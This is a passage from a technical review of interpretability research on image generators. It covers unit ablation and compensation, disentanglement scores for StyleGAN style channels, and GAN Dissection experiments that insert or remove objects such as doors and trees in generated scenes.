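A small example shows how this could produce closed lips. Suppose a lip unit in a later layer receives 1.0 from the rest of the face and −0.8 times the value of a teeth unit. When the teeth unit is at 1.5, the sum is −0.2 and the lip unit is off. When a researcher removes the teeth unit, the sum rises to 1.0 and the lip unit comes on. This happens because the teeth unit had been suppressing the lip unit, although it looks like a response to the damage.

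There is evidence for this kind of mechanism in language models. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four models that judge whether statements are true. They weakened the few neurons that carry most of the verdict by varying amounts and measured how the contributions of later components changed. Within the normal range of activations, the changes followed a straight line,

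E(λ) = own + γλ,

where λ is the strength of the original signal and γ is fixed. For 68 of the 81 components they examined, γ was reliably different from zero, and for 52 of those it was negative, meaning that the component already worked against the signal in the undamaged model. Removing the signal only released it.

A researcher could easily run the same experiment on the DCGAN by turning the teeth filters down in steps from 100% to 0% and watching the lips. In the example above, the lip unit would activate when the teeth unit fell to 1.25 and then rise steadily. An image generator may not follow such a simple rule, since generating a face involves many more units than giving a true-or-false verdict.

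Dixit and colleagues suggest that adversarial training explains what happens after filters are removed, but they did not test this. A discriminator does penalize incomplete faces, but the generated images it receives in training all come from an intact generator, so the generator gets no direct reward for coping with missing filters. Removing the teeth filters from a VAE decoder, which is normally trained without a discriminator, would test the explanation. If the lips also closed in that decoder, the effect would not require a discriminator.

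Whatever the mechanism, compensation makes small removals look less important than they are. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) measures this in a vision model rather than a face generator. Removing all six attention blocks from the smallest version reduced accuracy by about seven times the sum of the reductions from removing each block separately. Part of this excess could come from the size of the disturbance, so the study also disturbed the blocks by a matching amount without removing them. Across three model sizes, the accuracy loss was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the single effects for the real removals, and 1.4 to 2.5 times for the matched disturbances. Lesion studies of face generators could use a similar control. Without one, it is hard to say how much of a change comes from losing the "teeth" filters and how much would follow from any disturbance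 of the same size.

### Early and late layers

Dixit and colleagues found that early layers of the DCGAN carry facial features and late layers carry edges and texture. This agrees with the stretching experiment and with network bending, where changing early layers altered the layout of a face and changing late layers altered its colours. *Segmentation in Style* (2021), which clusters the feature maps of StyleGAN2, also reports that clusters in later layers are finer and less meaningful.

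The agreement isn't very surprising, given how these generators are built. In a 64×64 picture, one position in a 4×4 map corresponds to 16×16 pixels, about the size of an eye and its surroundings, while one position in a 32×32 map corresponds to 2×2 pixels. A late filter can only affect a small neighbourhood around each position, so it can add an edge but cannot determine whether a face has an open mouth. Training determines which features the early filters produce, but the order from large to small comes largely from the architecture.

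### How many groups are there?

No experiment has shown that a layer's units divide naturally into a particular number of groups. Besserve and colleagues settled on three clusters for a layer, and Broad and colleagues used three to five per layer of StyleGAN2. *Fantastic Style Channels and Where to Find Them* (2022) divides the channels of the same generator into about 20 to 40 clusters per layer. It merges channels with similar effects on the picture until the remaining groups are further apart than a set threshold, so a different threshold would give a different number. With the Louvain method, researchers don't have to choose the number in advance, but the result still depends on how they measure similarity between filters.

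The number of modules in the decoder depends on the chosen level of detail. A division into three can still reflect real structure, just as a country's regions and districts can both follow real borders. At the finest level, some single channels in StyleGAN2 control one attribute each, which a division into three groups would not show.

Looking at groups of channels may also be the wrong way to find some parts of a face. *Editing in Style* (2020) instead uses k-means to cluster the positions in a layer by their values across all channels. The clusters correspond to eyes, noses and mouths in a StyleGAN face generator, and to beds, pillows and windows in a bedroom generator. *PandA* (2022) goes further and, without any labelled regions, separates the activations into parts, which represent where something is, and appearances, which represent what it looks like.

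These results are consistent with a generator that has no eye channels. Every channel could be active at the eyes, as long as the mixture of values there differs from the mixture at the mouth. Influence maps can help distinguish this arrangement from one with separate channels for each part of the face. For each channel in the hair cluster, a researcher could use the maps from before the step that marks a quarter of the pixels to calculate what share of the channel's influence falls on hair. If hair covers a quarter of the picture, a share near 25% would mean that the channel has no particular connection with hair, while a share of 90% would make it reasonable to call it a hair channel.

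## Can one unit control one attribute?

A single unit can sometimes control a single attribute. *Learning to Generate Chairs, Tables and Cars with Convolutional Networks* (Dosovitskiy, Springenberg and colleagues, 2014) describes an early example, a network that draws chairs and was trained on pictures of 809 computer-modelled chairs. Its input is a full description of the picture rather than a random code, so it is neither a VAE decoder nor a GAN generator. The description lists which chair to draw, from what angle, and with what changes to its position, size, shape and colour.

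Dosovitskiy and colleagues took the activations for a normal chair and raised one unit at a time in the 1,024-unit fourth layer. They found a "zoom neuron" that enlarged the chair, and others that moved it up, stretched it, rotated it or turned it violet. Clockwise and anticlockwise rotation had separate units, and so did raising and lowering the colour saturation. This may be because a ReLU unit's output can't go below zero, which makes it awkward for one unit to represent two opposite changes.

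The zoom neuron is less surprising because the network received zoom as a separate input. During training, one number set how far to enlarge each chair, from 100% to 135%. The experiment showed that zoom still had its own unit after two layers that mix all the inputs. A decoder that learns from unlabelled photographs receives no such input.

In another test, Dosovitskiy and colleagues switched on one unit and set the rest of its layer to zero. In the convolutional layers nearest the input, a single unit (here one position in one channel) produced only a blurry cloud. Sharp chairs appeared only where many neighbouring units were active together. The researchers warn that activating single units gives a rough idea of what a layer represents, but can't show how the network works, because the network combines many units.

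### One number per channel

StyleGAN2 is a better test because its training includes no attribute labels. It also uses its code in an unusual way. A small network first turns z into an intermediate code, w, of 512 numbers. Each layer of the generator then computes from w one number for every channel that enters it. This number, the channel's style parameter, scales what the channel contributes to the next set of maps. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, give the rule as

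v′_ijp = s_i · v_ijp,

where s_i is the style parameter of incoming channel i, and v_ijp is the trained weight from that channel to outgoing channel j at position p in the filter. A second step keeps each outgoing map at roughly its usual strength:

v″_ijp = v′_ijp / √(Σ (v′_ijp)² + ε).

The sum covers all incoming channels and filter positions, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

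Suppose only two channels enter a layer, each with a single weight of 1 and a style parameter of 1. After normalization, both weights are 0.71. Raising the first style parameter to 3 changes them to 0.95 and 0.32, so the first channel's contribution grows by only a third, while the second's falls by more than half. Real layers have up to 512 incoming channels. With 512 equally strong channels, the same change would nearly triple the first channel's contribution and reduce each of the others by less than 1%.

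Raising a style parameter is related to switching on a unit, but it rescales the channel's activations, like multiplication in network bending, instead of replacing them with a chosen value. It therefore can't activate a channel that is zero everywhere.

The generator for 1024×1024 faces has 9,088 style parameters. Of these, 6,048 scale ordinary channels, and the other 3,040 belong to layers that convert the maps into colours. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, studied both kinds. The colour layers affected only colour and had no localised effects, so most of the results concern the 6,048. (Broad and colleagues counted 5,056 channels in this generator, apparently because they counted the maps that leave each layer and omitted the first layer.)

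### Three scores for disentanglement

Wu and colleagues first tested whether style parameters correspond to attributes more closely than the numbers in z or w. They generated 500,000 faces and ran 40 classifiers on them, one for each CelebA label. For each of the 31 attributes common enough to study, they used the 2% of faces with the highest classifier scores and the 2% with the lowest. They then trained models to predict the attributes from z, from w or from the style parameters, and measured how much each number contributed to each prediction.

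This gives a table of importances with one row per number and one column per attribute. *DCI-ES* (2022) and *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) explain how to turn such a table into three scores.

Disentanglement is high if each number matters for only one attribute. For number i it is

D_i = 1 − H(P_i) / log K,

where P_i is the way its importance divides among the K attributes, and H is entropy. The score is 1 if all the importance falls on one attribute and 0 if it is spread evenly over all of them. Completeness applies the same formula to the columns, and is high if each attribute depends on only one number. Informativeness measures how accurately the numbers predict the attributes.

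| | Numbers | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input code z | 512 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Intermediate code w | 512 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Style parameters | 9,088 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The scores are easier to interpret as counts. An attribute that depended equally on about three style parameters would have a completeness of 0.87. The score for w corresponds to about 15 equally important numbers per attribute, and the score for z to about 140. A style parameter that mattered equally for two or three attributes would have a disentanglement of 0.75. So the typical style parameter is fairly specific, but the scores don't show a one-to-one match between parameters and attributes.

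Counts also correct for completeness's bias towards longer lists. An attribute that depends equally on ten numbers has a completeness of 0.63 when there are 512 to choose from, and 0.75 when there are 9,088. Some of the style parameters' lead in completeness is therefore due to their larger number, but the difference in counts, three against 15, is still large.

*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) objects to using entropy at all. Suppose 70% of a channel's importance falls on grey hair and 1% on each of the 30 other attributes. Its disentanglement score is 0.52, while a channel split evenly between grey hair and glasses scores 0.80, although most people would call the first channel more specific.

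The evidence is also only correlational. If two channels always rise and fall together, a model can predict grey hair equally well from either one, even if only one of them affects hair.

The ranking holds in other generators. For the later StyleGAN3, Alaluf, Patashnik and colleagues (2022), in *Third Time's the Charm?*, found scores of 0.89, 0.76 and 0.99 for the style parameters, again higher than those for z and w. *LatentSwap3D* (2022) tested three generators that model faces in three dimensions, and in each, an intermediate code scored better than the input code.

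### Matching channels to parts of the face

To find out which part of the picture a channel changes, Wu and colleagues used gradients. The gradient at a pixel is the rate at which it changes as the style parameter rises slightly. Their method has five steps:

1. Generate a face and compute a map of one channel's gradients on a 32×32 grid.
2. Use a segmentation network, which labels the parts of a picture, to mark each cell as hair, mouth, ear and so on.
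3. For each region, keep as many of the strongest gradient cells as the region has cells.
4. Count how many of these cells lie inside the region, and divide by the square of the region's size.
5. Repeat for 1,000 faces. Call the channel locally active if the same region scores highest on most of them, and at least twice as often as the runner-up.

Dividing by the square favours small regions, sometimes heavily. Suppose hair covers 300 cells and an ear covers ten. A channel whose 300 strongest cells match the hair exactly scores 300/300², or about 0.003, for hair. If even one of its ten strongest cells lies on the ear, it scores 1/10², or 0.01, for the ear, which is higher. The last step removes accidental matches, but a hair channel that is consistently strongest around the ears could still be put in the wrong group.

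In the face generator, 1,871 of the 6,048 channels were locally active. Clothes accounted for 34.9% of them and hair for 21%. The share was lower in other generators. The car generator had 913 local channels out of 5,952, mostly on windows and wheels, and the bedroom generator had 421 out of 5,376, most often on the bed. Nearly all the local channels were in the middle layers.

The other 4,177 channels in the face generator may still affect the image. A channel that turns the head or changes the lighting would fail the test because it affects many regions at once. A channel that affects the eyes and the mouth equally would also fail.

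Local channels can be very specific. Wu and colleagues show four channels that act on the ear region and separately control whether the ear is visible, what shape it has, and whether it has an earring. Other channels change one feature of a bed or a car without changing the rest. Wu and colleagues also found that even two channels acting on the same region usually worked independently.

These examples come from the top of the list, though. Wu and colleagues looked at the most localised channels for nine regions and counted those whose effect seemed meaningful to them. Among the top ten, the count ranged from four for ears and necks to ten for eyebrows and background. Across the nine regions, 82% of the top five channels were meaningful, 69% of the top ten and 57% of the top 20. Only 46% of the channels ranked 11th to 20th were meaningful, so the share among all 1,871 channels may be much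 lower. A channel can also act on one region without changing anything a viewer could name.

### Finding the channel for an attribute

The gradient method starts with a channel and finds a region. To start with an attribute instead, Wu and colleagues need only 10 to 30 generated faces that have it:

1. For each face and channel, compute δ = (s − μ_p) / σ_p, where s is the style parameter, and μ_p and σ_p are its mean and standard deviation over all generated faces.
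2. Find the mean μ_e and the standard deviation σ_e of δ over the example faces.
3. Rank the channels by θ = |μ_e| / σ_e.

A channel ranks high if it differs from its usual value by a similar amount on every example. Suppose that a channel averages 1.0 over all faces, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and has a value of 1.3 on a grey-haired face. Then δ is 1.5. This table shows three invented channels on three grey-haired faces:

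| Channel | δ on each face | Mean | Standard deviation | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.41 | 4.9 |
| B | −1.0, 3.0, 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.16 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.28, 0.30, 0.32 | 0.3 | 0.016 | 18 |

Channels A and B have the same mean, but B ranks far lower because its values are inconsistent. The formula has a weakness, though. Channel C ranks first although it barely differs from normal, because its three values happen to be close together. Such a coincidence quickly becomes less likely with more examples, which is one reason to use 20 or 30.

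A high θ shows only a correlation, so channels for wrinkles or glasses can also rank high for grey hair. Wu and colleagues therefore ended with an intervention, changing each of the top 30 channels and judging the resulting pictures by eye.

They did this for 26 of the 40 CelebA attributes, using 1,000 examples for each. They left out attributes that were rare, ambiguous or too ordinary. For 16 of the 26, at least one channel controlled the attribute by itself, and for 14 of those the top-ranked channel did. Smiling, lipstick and grey hair had one such channel each, while eyeglasses had four.

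Even in these successful cases, channels and labels don't always match one to one. Black hair and blond hair share a channel, presumably because adjusting it in one direction darkens the hair and in the other lightens it. Bangs and receding hairlines share three channels. The earring channel also changes how masculine or feminine the face looks.

Wu and colleagues say that the several channels for hairstyles are not redundant, because each controls a different style. *Fantastic Style Channels and Where to Find Them* argues that the generator as a whole does have redundant channels, since more than 300 affect hair, and proposes a way to pick a small, varied selection. Both could be right, since eight channels for bangs may differ while hundreds of others make similar small changes.

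Wu and colleagues tested small example sets by drawing random groups of 10, 20 or 30 faces for sideburns, smiling and grey hair. They counted a group as a success if the top five channels included one they had already confirmed. When they considered only channels that act on the relevant part of the face, groups of 20 succeeded more than 92% of the time. The test covered only three attributes, all of which were already known to have a suitable channel.

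Igaue, Correia-Caeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions*, adapted the formula for a generator of macaque faces. To find channels for an open mouth, they averaged θ over expressions with an open mouth and subtracted the average over expressions without one. The subtraction removes channels that respond to expressions in general. Changing the top five channels opened and closed the mouth, and changing another five opened and closed the eyes. Some single channels controlled gaze direction, eye size or the shape of the top of the head. Much of the training data came from applying the same animated expressions to many monkeys, which may have helped the generator separate expression from identity.

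### The ten failures

Wu and colleagues found no single channel that cleanly controlled any of the other ten attributes, which include "young", "chubby", "big lips" and "high cheekbones". They explain that these tend to occur with other attributes in the photographs. "Young" is a combination of attributes, and they did find separate channels for wrinkles, grey hair and glasses.

Yan, Zhao and Shen (2023) reached a similar result with a different method in *Attribute-Specific Manipulation Based on Layer-Wise Channels*. They computed how strongly a classifier's output responds to each style parameter, and found a channel for "young" that smooths wrinkles. Changing only that channel leaves an old person's hair and eyebrows as they were. They concluded that one channel is enough for some attributes, such as lipstick, while others, such as eyeglasses, need several.

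The gradient method found channels for two of the ten attributes on which ranking by θ had failed. One channel arches the eyebrows and the other makes them bushier. At least 18 of the 26 attributes therefore have a channel of their own.

Bad labels could explain other failures. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people label faces independently. The two labelers agreed at least 95% of the time on only 12 of the 40 attributes, and their agreement on high cheekbones was essentially random. A classifier trained on such labels may not detect high cheekbones at all, so the failure would be weak evidence about the generator.

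### Does anything else change?

A channel that adds grey hair isn't a clean control if it also adds wrinkles. To measure side effects, the StyleSpace study introduced a score called Attribute Dependency. The researcher changes a face until the classifier's raw score for the target attribute has moved by a set amount, then measures how far the scores for the other k attributes have moved:

mean-AD = average over faces of (1/k) Σ Δl_i / σ_i,

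where Δl_i is the size of the change in the score for attribute i, and σ_i is that score's standard deviation over many generated faces. If an edit to hair colour moved three other scores by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 standard deviations, the mean-AD would be 0.3. A second version, max-AD, takes the largest change, here 0.6.

*StyleSpace Analysis* compares editing single channels with GANSpace and InterFaceGAN, which both move w, on three attributes: gender, grey hair and lipstick. The single-channel edits had lower mean-AD and max-AD for all three, whatever the size of the edit. They also changed the person's identity less, as measured by a face-recognition network. In the pictures, the InterFaceGAN edit for grey hair added wrinkles, and the GANSpace edit for lipstick lightened the face.

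This comparison matches the size of the target change, which makes it much fairer than the one between low-active and random units, where the two methods disturbed the pictures by different amounts. The study also measured how much the classifiers' scores vary when nothing important changes, by altering only the random texture of the hair, skin and background. The main weakness is that all three chosen attributes have a good single channel, so the comparison doesn't cover the attributes on which single channels fail.

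The classifiers are themselves biased. The lipstick classifier may miss lipstick on a man who is clearly wearing it, because few men in CelebA wear lipstick. The score therefore uses changes in the classifier's output rather than its yes-or-no answers. But if the gender classifier relies on lipstick, an edit that alters only the lips will also change that classifier's output, so even a perfect edit could have a mean-AD above zero.

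Whether a channel changes only one attribute also depends on the other style parameters. To edit a photograph, a researcher must first find settings that reproduce it. Adjusting all the style parameters freely gives the closest match, but later edits to that face cause obvious artefacts. Adjusting only w gives a looser match but more natural edits. This is probably because free adjustment reaches combinations of parameters that no w produces, and a channel that works well on ordinary generated faces may not work well with those combinations.

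### How many channels does an edit use?

A change of expression or head angle usually involves several channels. *Generative Fields* (He, Henderson and Pugeault, 2025) trains a network to give a generated face the pose and expression of a person in a photograph. The network can adjust any of the 4,928 style parameters in the generator, which makes 256×256 pictures.

When He and colleagues edited one face to match ten photographs, a few parameters changed a lot and most changed little. They listed the 50 parameters that changed most in each edit. The ten lists could have contained 500 different parameters but contained only 94, and a handful appeared in every list. This is good evidence that different poses and expressions rely on many of the same channels, at least for this face.

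The result from He and colleagues doesn't show that 50 channels are enough to change a face's pose. Suppose that the 50 largest changes average 0.7 and the other 4,878 average 0.05. The small changes then add up to about 244, compared with 35 for the large ones. For the mouth region, Yan and colleagues found that the 200 most influential of 9,088 style parameters accounted for 40.6% of the total gradient strength, so the other parameters accounted for most of it. The ranking by He and colleagues also used the raw size of each change, although a change of 1 may be large for one channel and small for another. They could settle the question by applying only the top 50 changes and checking whether the face still takes on the new pose.

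The paper's title refers to the area of the picture that one position in a layer can affect. In this generator, that area is 3×3 pixels for a position that feeds the last filter and 7×7 one layer earlier. It reaches 59×59 in the middle of the generator and is larger than the whole picture in the first layers. The average face is about 142 pixels wide, so He and colleagues predicted that only early layers could rotate a head.

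They tested this by limiting the changes to certain layers. When only the first three layers could change, whose fields are at least 251 pixels wide, the pose error was 0.67, the lowest of the five settings they compared. The expression error was 0.028, against 0.016 when the first eight layers could change. Early layers are therefore enough for pose, while expression also needs the middle ones.

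Using only later layers, with fields of 7 to 59 pixels, gave a pose error of 0.84, lower than the 0.99 for the first eight layers, although it should have made the pose much worse. The pictures show that the heads had not properly turned. The generator had torn and stretched the faces until the software that measures head angle gave the right reading.

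## When does switching on units add an object to a scene?

Switching on units adds an object mainly where the object fits the rest of the scene. In a GAN that generates churches, switching on the same 20 units can add a door to a wall but usually adds nothing to the sky. This effect of context is easier to see in scenes than in faces because a scene has many places where an object could go.

The main evidence comes from GAN Dissection, in which Bau and colleagues matched units to objects and then switched those units on and off. An earlier experiment only removed objects.

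### Removing windows from bedrooms

Radford and colleagues tried to stop a DCGAN from generating windows in bedrooms. They generated 150 bedrooms and drew 52 boxes around windows by hand. They fitted a logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each feature map a weight, to predict from a late layer's activations whether a position was on a window. They then set the 200 maps with positive weights to zero and generated new bedrooms.

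Most of the windows disappeared. Some turned into doors or mirrors, which look similar to windows. The pictures got worse, but the rooms kept their general layout. Radford and colleagues took this as a sign that the generator represents objects separately from the arrangement of the scene.

The experiment shows that removing units can remove an object, but it is weak evidence that those 200 maps are specifically for windows. If the layer was the 256-map one in the standard DCGAN design, the experiment removed over three-quarters of its maps. Removing 200 random maps might also have deleted many windows, but the paper does not report that comparison or a count of the remaining windows.

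### Matching units to objects

Bau and colleagues looked for much smaller sets of units. They studied Progressive GANs (the PGGAN design described earlier) trained on LSUN scenes. Their first step, dissection, measures how well the places where a unit is active match the places where an object appears:

1. Generate a picture and save the unit's feature map.
2. Enlarge the map to the size of the picture, and mark every pixel where it exceeds a threshold.
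3. Run a segmentation network on the picture to mark every pixel that belongs to the object, such as a tree.
4. Repeat for many pictures and compare the two sets of marks.

The measure of agreement is intersection over union,

IoU = E|M ∧ S| / E|M ∨ S|,

where M is the set of pixels marked for the unit, S is the set marked for the object, and E averages over pictures. The top counts the pixels in both sets, and the bottom counts those in at least one.

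As an example, take two pictures of 16 patches each:

| | Unit active | Tree present | Both | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Picture 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 8 | 8 | 5 | 11 |

The IoU is 5/11, or 0.45. A perfect match would give 1.

For each unit and object, Bau and colleagues chose the threshold that makes the unit's marks as informative as possible about the object's marks. The segmentation network recognises 336 kinds of object, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. They also split each object into top, bottom, left and right halves, so that a unit can match the top of a chair, for example.

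One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34. The tables varied in colour, shape and viewing angle, so the unit was not specific to one pattern of pixels. But if the unit marks an area equal to that of the tables, an IoU of 0.34 means only about half of the marked area falls on a table.

To count as a match, a unit needed an IoU above 0.05 and had to agree with the segmentation on more than 75% of pixels. A unit can meet both thresholds for a large object by chance. If sofas cover 10% of the pixels, a randomly placed mask of the same size overlaps them on 1% of the picture, and together the mask and sofas cover 19%. The mask therefore has an IoU of 0.053 and agrees with the segmentation on 82% of pixels. For an object that covers 1% of the pixels, a random mask of the same size has an IoU of only 0.005. The counts for lamps and doors are therefore more trustworthy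 than those for walls and ceilings.

### Do people agree with the labels?

Bau and colleagues asked online workers to describe the 512 units in the fourth layer of a living-room generator. For each unit, five to nine workers looked at the pictures that activated it most, with the active patches highlighted, and gave a one- or two-word description.

For 201 units (39%), at least half of the labels used the same word. Dissection gave 154 of these units a confident label, which matched that word in 104 cases and was usually close to it in the rest, such as "ottoman" for "sofa". Other workers then rated the 154 automatic labels, and a majority accepted the label for 149 units.

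For the other five, the two methods used different pictures: the workers saw only the 20 with the highest activation, while dissection used 1,000. One unit was active on a sofa in most of the top 20, but on the ceiling in most of the larger sample. The strongest examples can therefore give the wrong idea of what a unit usually does. Dissection also misses some patterns because the segmentation network has no label for them. It could not be used to name a unit that was active on the white bars at the top and bottom of some pictures, though people agreed on what the pattern was.

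The other 311 units had no agreed label. They may still affect the image, since a unit could change the lighting or have an effect only in combination with others.

### Objects in the middle layers

Bau and colleagues then dissected every layer of a living-room generator. In the first layer, almost no units matched objects, though two tended to match the ceiling. Layers 4 to 7 had many units that matched objects and their parts. From layer 10 onwards, units mostly matched materials, edges and colours, similar to the late filters in the face DCGAN, which carried edges and texture.

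The measure may partly explain why so few object units were found in the first layer. That layer's maps are 4×4 grids, so each position covers 64×64 pixels of the final picture. A map this coarse can't trace the outline of a lamp, even if the unit controls lamps, but it can match a ceiling, which may be why the two exceptions were ceiling units.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, updated the method and found a similar pattern in a kitchen generator. The fifth layer, which matched the most kinds of object and part, had 19 units for whole objects, 41 for parts, one for a material and six for colours. In an image classifier, the object units were instead concentrated in the last convolutional layers. This makes sense because a classifier turns pixels into a category, while a generator produces pixels as its output.

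The kind of scene determines which objects have units. Kitchen generators had units for stoves and cabinets, and a conference-room generator had separate units for people's heads and bodies. The training method also affects how many kinds of object, part and material have a matching unit. Giving the discriminator statistics about whole batches of pictures, which encourages variety, increased that number by more than 40%.

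A unit that matches an object well may not be the only one that can produce it. In the kitchen generator, unit 314 matched parts of windows. Its highest activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture had a large window, compared with 50% for guessing. But the generator also produced some large windows while this unit was inactive, so other units must be able to produce them.

### Forcing units on and off

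A match between a unit and an object is only correlational, so the second step of GAN Dissection is to intervene. Bau and colleagues choose a set of units and some positions in the feature map. They switch the units off at those positions to get one picture, and force them to a high value k to get another. The average causal effect, or ACE, is the difference between the two in how much of the object is present:

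ACE = E[s(x_on)] − E[s(x_off)],

where s marks the object's pixels at the chosen positions and E averages over pictures and positions. They divide this by the amount of the object in ordinary pictures, so that rare and common objects are comparable.

Suppose trees normally cover 20% of a picture, but 30% when some units are switched on and 10% when they are switched off. The difference is 20 points, so the normalised effect is 1. Another set of units might raise coverage to 40% when on but leave it at 20% when off. The normalised effect is again 1, although switching those units off removes no trees. Insertion and removal therefore also need to be examined separately.

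Bau and colleagues set k to the unit's average activation at positions where the object is present, giving more weight to positions that the object covers more fully. If a door unit's activation is 3 where a door fills the position and 2 where a door fills half of it, k is (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) / 1.5, or about 2.7. Such an average is much lower than twice the maximum, which Das and colleagues used for digits. A unit could plausibly reach this value when the generator draws a door on its own.

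### Finding the 20 units

Objects tend to depend on several units, so the aim is to find the set with the largest effect. A 512-unit layer has about 4 × 10³⁵ possible sets of 20, too many to test. Bau and colleagues instead give each unit a number α between 0 and 1, which says how strongly to intervene on it. If r is a unit's current activation, then

- partly switching it off changes r to (1 − α)r
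- partly switching it on changes r to αk + (1 − α)r.

Each unit's α value starts in proportion to its IoU score. Gradient descent then adjusts these values to increase the causal effect, with a penalty on large values to encourage using few units. The 20 units with the highest final α values form the set.

The search takes half its positions from places that already contain the object and half from places that would gain it if all 512 units were set to their k values. This keeps a search for door units from sampling mostly sky and grass. The later insertion tests use random positions, so they include places where a door can't appear.

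In the simpler 2020 version, Bau and colleagues choose the 20 units with the highest IoU and force each one to the level it exceeds at only 1% of positions. They select the units by correlation, but the intervention still tests whether those units affect the object.

### What disappears and what only shrinks

In the conference-room generator, switching off a set of 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on the set. Tables and chairs became smaller or fewer but rarely disappeared.

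Results also varied between scenes. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms, but in other scenes they often shrank or turned into similar objects such as paintings. In bedrooms, windows were as hard to remove as tables and chairs were in conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned that the scene requires it. For example, conference rooms have chairs, and building codes require bedrooms to have windows.

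A simpler explanation is that common objects have more units. In one living-room generator, 65 units in a single layer matched sofas, so switching off 20 would leave at least 45 on. Radford and colleagues removed most bedroom windows by switching off 200 maps, although in a different GAN and layer. Bau and colleagues could test the two explanations by switching off every unit that matches tables. If the tables then disappeared, they would have persisted earlier because of the extra units, not because of a rule that the room must have a table.

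In the 2020 paper, switching off 20 units in the church generator removed 53.3% of tree pixels, measured over 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. Bau and colleagues infer that the generator had already computed the parts of the building behind the trees.

The pictures alone don't show that the generator had already computed what was behind the trees. The later layers may have produced the walls only once the tree signal was gone, just as closed lips appeared when Dixit and colleagues removed the filters for teeth. One could check by measuring window units in later layers, at positions behind a tree, before and after removing the tree. If the units were already active before the removal, the generator had computed the hidden windows rather than filling them in afterwards.

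### Doors on walls but not in the sky

To test insertion, Bau and colleagues switched on 20 door units in the fourth layer of the church generator. In the 2020 paper, this layer has 512 units on an 8×8 grid, so each position covers about 32×32 pixels of the final image. Switching on the door units at one position changes 20 of the layer's 32,768 values, or 0.06%.

Forcing the 20 units on was often enough to add a door to a building. The forced values were the same each time, but the doors varied in size, material, style and orientation to match the buildings. The 20 units therefore contribute something like "door at this position", and the surrounding activations determine what the door looks like.

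Inserting a door worked especially well where there was already a window, and it also worked on brick. Where there was already a small door, the insertion sometimes made it larger. Adding a door to trees or sky was nearly impossible. The 2020 experiment confirmed this pattern by testing every position in 10,000 pictures, about 640,000 insertions.

A segmentation network counted the doors and might have missed a faint, door-like smear in the sky, but this probably isn't the main reason for the result. The example pictures show no new door on trees, and the insertion changed the generator's last hidden layers less near trees and sky than near buildings.

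Switching on the door units in open sky usually had little visible effect, which is surprising in light of the work on modules. The door units are not a module by Besserve and colleagues' definition, because no code seems to combine an active door signal with open sky. Forcing such an unfamiliar combination could easily have distorted the picture.

Averages are also misleading because the effect depends on context. If door units add a door at 5% of positions and do nothing at the rest, their average effect is small, even though they are very effective on walls. Bau and colleagues avoid this problem by also reporting the effect for each kind of background.

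GAN Paint is an interactive program that uses the same units. Each brush switches 20 units on or off where the user paints. According to the project page, the program doesn't always do what the user wants. Painting a door on a building adds one, but painting a door in the sky typically does nothing.

### How later layers cancel a door

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *On the Units of GANs*, describe the door units they switch on as a request for a door, which later layers can veto. That is, the door units are only one input to those layers, and other inputs can outweigh them.

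Bau and colleagues inserted doors at many positions and measured how much each later layer changed. They divided the change in each channel by the channel's usual size and averaged the results. The effect grew from layer to layer and peaked at layer 12. They also plotted insertions that visibly changed the picture separately from those that did not.

Part of this growth may come from the signal spreading rather than getting stronger. The insertion initially changes one of 64 positions, or 1.6% of the map. After the map is enlarged to 16×16, a 3×3 filter can spread the change to 16 of 256 positions, or 6%, and from 20 channels to all 512. A large average change in a later layer therefore doesn't mean that a door is forming there.

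Bau and colleagues left open how the later layers suppress the signal. There are at least two possibilities: the sky might inhibit the door, or the door might need support from a wall. Suppose a ReLU unit in a later layer draws the door and receives 0.8 from the inserted door units. In the first case, the sky contributes −1.5 and the wall contributes nothing. In the second, the sky contributes nothing and the wall contributes 0.7, but a constant of −1.0 is also added to the unit's input.

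| Weighted sum at the later unit | Sky works against the door | Door needs a wall |
|---|---|---|
| Door units on, at a wall | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Door units on, in the sky | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| Same, with the sky units off | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Door units at double strength, in the sky | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Under both explanations, a door appears on the wall but not in the sky. They differ once the sky units are off, which would be simple to test. Doubling the strength would test whether the veto is absolute or just a threshold that the usual value of k doesn't reach, but it would not distinguish the two explanations, because a door appears under both.

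A newer method could answer the question more directly. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traces how internal features affect one another in FLUX.1, a text-to-image diffusion model. It replaces parts of the network with approximations that are easier to interpret, and splits the input to one feature into positive and negative contributions from earlier features, even when that feature is off. For a door feature in the sky, this could show whether sky features suppress it or wall features are missing. However, each analysis covers one feature at one position and denoising step, and takes about 40 minutes on a high-end graphics card. Mazur and colleagues applied the method to diffusion models, not to GANs.

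### Units that draw artefacts

Some units are linked to artefacts such as smears or transparent walls. To find them, Bau and colleagues looked at the ten pictures that activated each unit most strongly and flagged the units whose pictures had obvious defects. They found 20 such units among the 512 in one layer in about ten minutes.

Switching off these 20 units improved the pictures. The FID fell from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. People preferred the edited picture to the original in 72.4% of comparisons, against 49.9% for random units. *On the Units of GANs* gives different FID figures, a fall from 52.87 to 32.11, but the relative improvement is about the same.

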